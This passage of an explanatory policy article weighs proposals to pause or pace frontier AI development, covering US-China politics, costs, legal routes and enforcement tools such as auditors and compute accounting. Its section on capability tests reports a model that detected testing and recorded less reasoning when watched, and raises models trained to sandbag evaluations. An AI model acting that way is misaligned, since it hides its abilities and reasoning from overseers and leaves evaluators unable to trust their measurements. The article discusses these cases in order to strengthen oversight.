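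Neither the American nor the Chinese government currently wants such a rule. In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying the United States was leading China and "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, dismissed the American companies' warnings as fearmongering. The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as Alberto reports.

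But the plan included chip controls, so Chinese officials were not responding to an offer of equal restraint, and how they would respond to one is still unknown. China's own AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend toward AI improving itself. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not limit training, but the two governments could start with one.

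### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, mention new cures and abundant robotic labor. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that a halt to new training would leave current models in use, and Albergotti thinks those models could support years of growth. Even so, some cures would come later, and people who needed them would die in the meantime.

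About 60 million people die each year. If delaying advanced AI by a year lowered the chance of human extinction by 1 percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives on average, out of a world population of 8 billion. That is more than the number who would die because of the delay, even if advanced AI would have prevented every death that year. The comparison favors slowing down only if the delay would reduce the risk by that much, which is disputed.

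A government that can stop dangerous models can also use that power against companies it dislikes. Fixed limits on computing power are harder to abuse in this way than risk assessments. The same limit applies to every company, and a secret exemption is fairly easy to expose, while bias in a risk assessment is much harder to prove.

A permanent worldwide halt would require far more control than a one-year cap on a handful of American companies, so the worry about concentrated power is much more serious. Supporters of a halt reply that governments restrict nuclear material without becoming totalitarian, and that large data centers are hard to hide. However, researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. To keep a halt effective for decades, governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters and perhaps restrict research itself.

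### What happens when a pause ends?

Companies could come out of a pause with more chips and better ideas than they started with, and then advance faster than if they had never stopped. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position. He is more open to pacing, which lets governments adjust the speed of development as conditions change.

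The AI Futures Project also worries that a long international agreement could leave large stocks of unused computing power. If the agreement collapsed, an abrupt race could follow. Inference-only chips would reduce this danger because they would be of little use for training. Under a cap like Larsen and Dean's, regulators could also raise the permitted share a few percentage points at a time and stop if problems appeared. Neither remedy would prevent people from discovering better training methods during the pause.

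### Who could impose a limit?

Companies can't agree on such a rule among themselves without legal risk, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit their output. Amodei wants the government to provide narrow exemptions for safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. A law imposing the limit directly would largely avoid the problem, since companies wouldn't need to agree with each other.

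The AI Futures Project thinks the federal government could require a slowdown today with little preparation. A commenter on its blog doubts that existing statutes allow it. The commenter argues that the Defense Production Act exists to make factories produce more, and courts might not let officials use it to restrict data centers. Writing a regulation also routinely takes 12 to 24 months, and companies could then sue. These are only one commenter's arguments, but they suggest that a durable limit would need a new law.

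Public opinion would probably not prevent such a rule. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if development slows, and that 67 percent think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2 percent think it is too slow. He also thinks it is realistic to get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster.

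The president could still veto the bill. Overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin doubts they could win that many without weakening the bill until it did little. He sees better prospects for measures that both parties already like, such as requiring companies to secure their models against Chinese theft before training stronger ones. That requirement would be a limited common rule, because no American company could train its next model until it met the standard.

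### What partial measures can build

Officials could not yet enforce most of these limits, even if they became law. They would need people inside the companies, reliable accounts of how companies use their computers, and good measurements of what unreleased models can do. Partial measures can supply some of this.

| What a common rule needs | Where it stands in December 2026 | What is still missing |
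|---|---|---|
| Auditors inside companies | METR works inside Anthropic, four assessors have agreements with OpenAI, and six companies have agreed to hire auditors | A legal right of access that companies can't narrow |
| Accounts of computing power | Detailed proposals | Regular reports checked by an outsider |
| Measurements of capability | Public indexes, company tests, and OpenAI's perplexity data | Dependable tests of unreleased models |
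| Verification between countries | Early research | Monitoring equipment that both sides trust |

Computing accounts may be the most useful of these. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on AI research depends on them, including limits that don't mention computing power. For instance, a company barred from using its newest model for research could break the rule on machines that no auditor watches. An auditor can rule this out only by accounting for all the company's machines. The accounts would let companies prove to one another that they were keeping to a limit, though they would not slow anyone down by themselves.

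Capability tests are less dependable. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A company that wanted to avoid a threshold might also train a model to do badly on the test. The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors search the company's records for signs of cheating and train the model further on the relevant tasks, which should bring out any hidden abilities.

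International checks need the longest preparation. HotAir is probably right that Chinese companies would not admit Western auditors, so an agreement would have to rely more on equipment, such as devices that monitor traffic inside data centers. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the United States and China had to stop suddenly without this equipment, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend funding verification technology now, although they are not sure that slowing down will ever be worthwhile.

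How much a partial measure helps therefore depends on its details. Auditors learn how to enforce a speed limit by verifying what a company's computers are doing, but not by merely checking whether the company followed its own safety framework.
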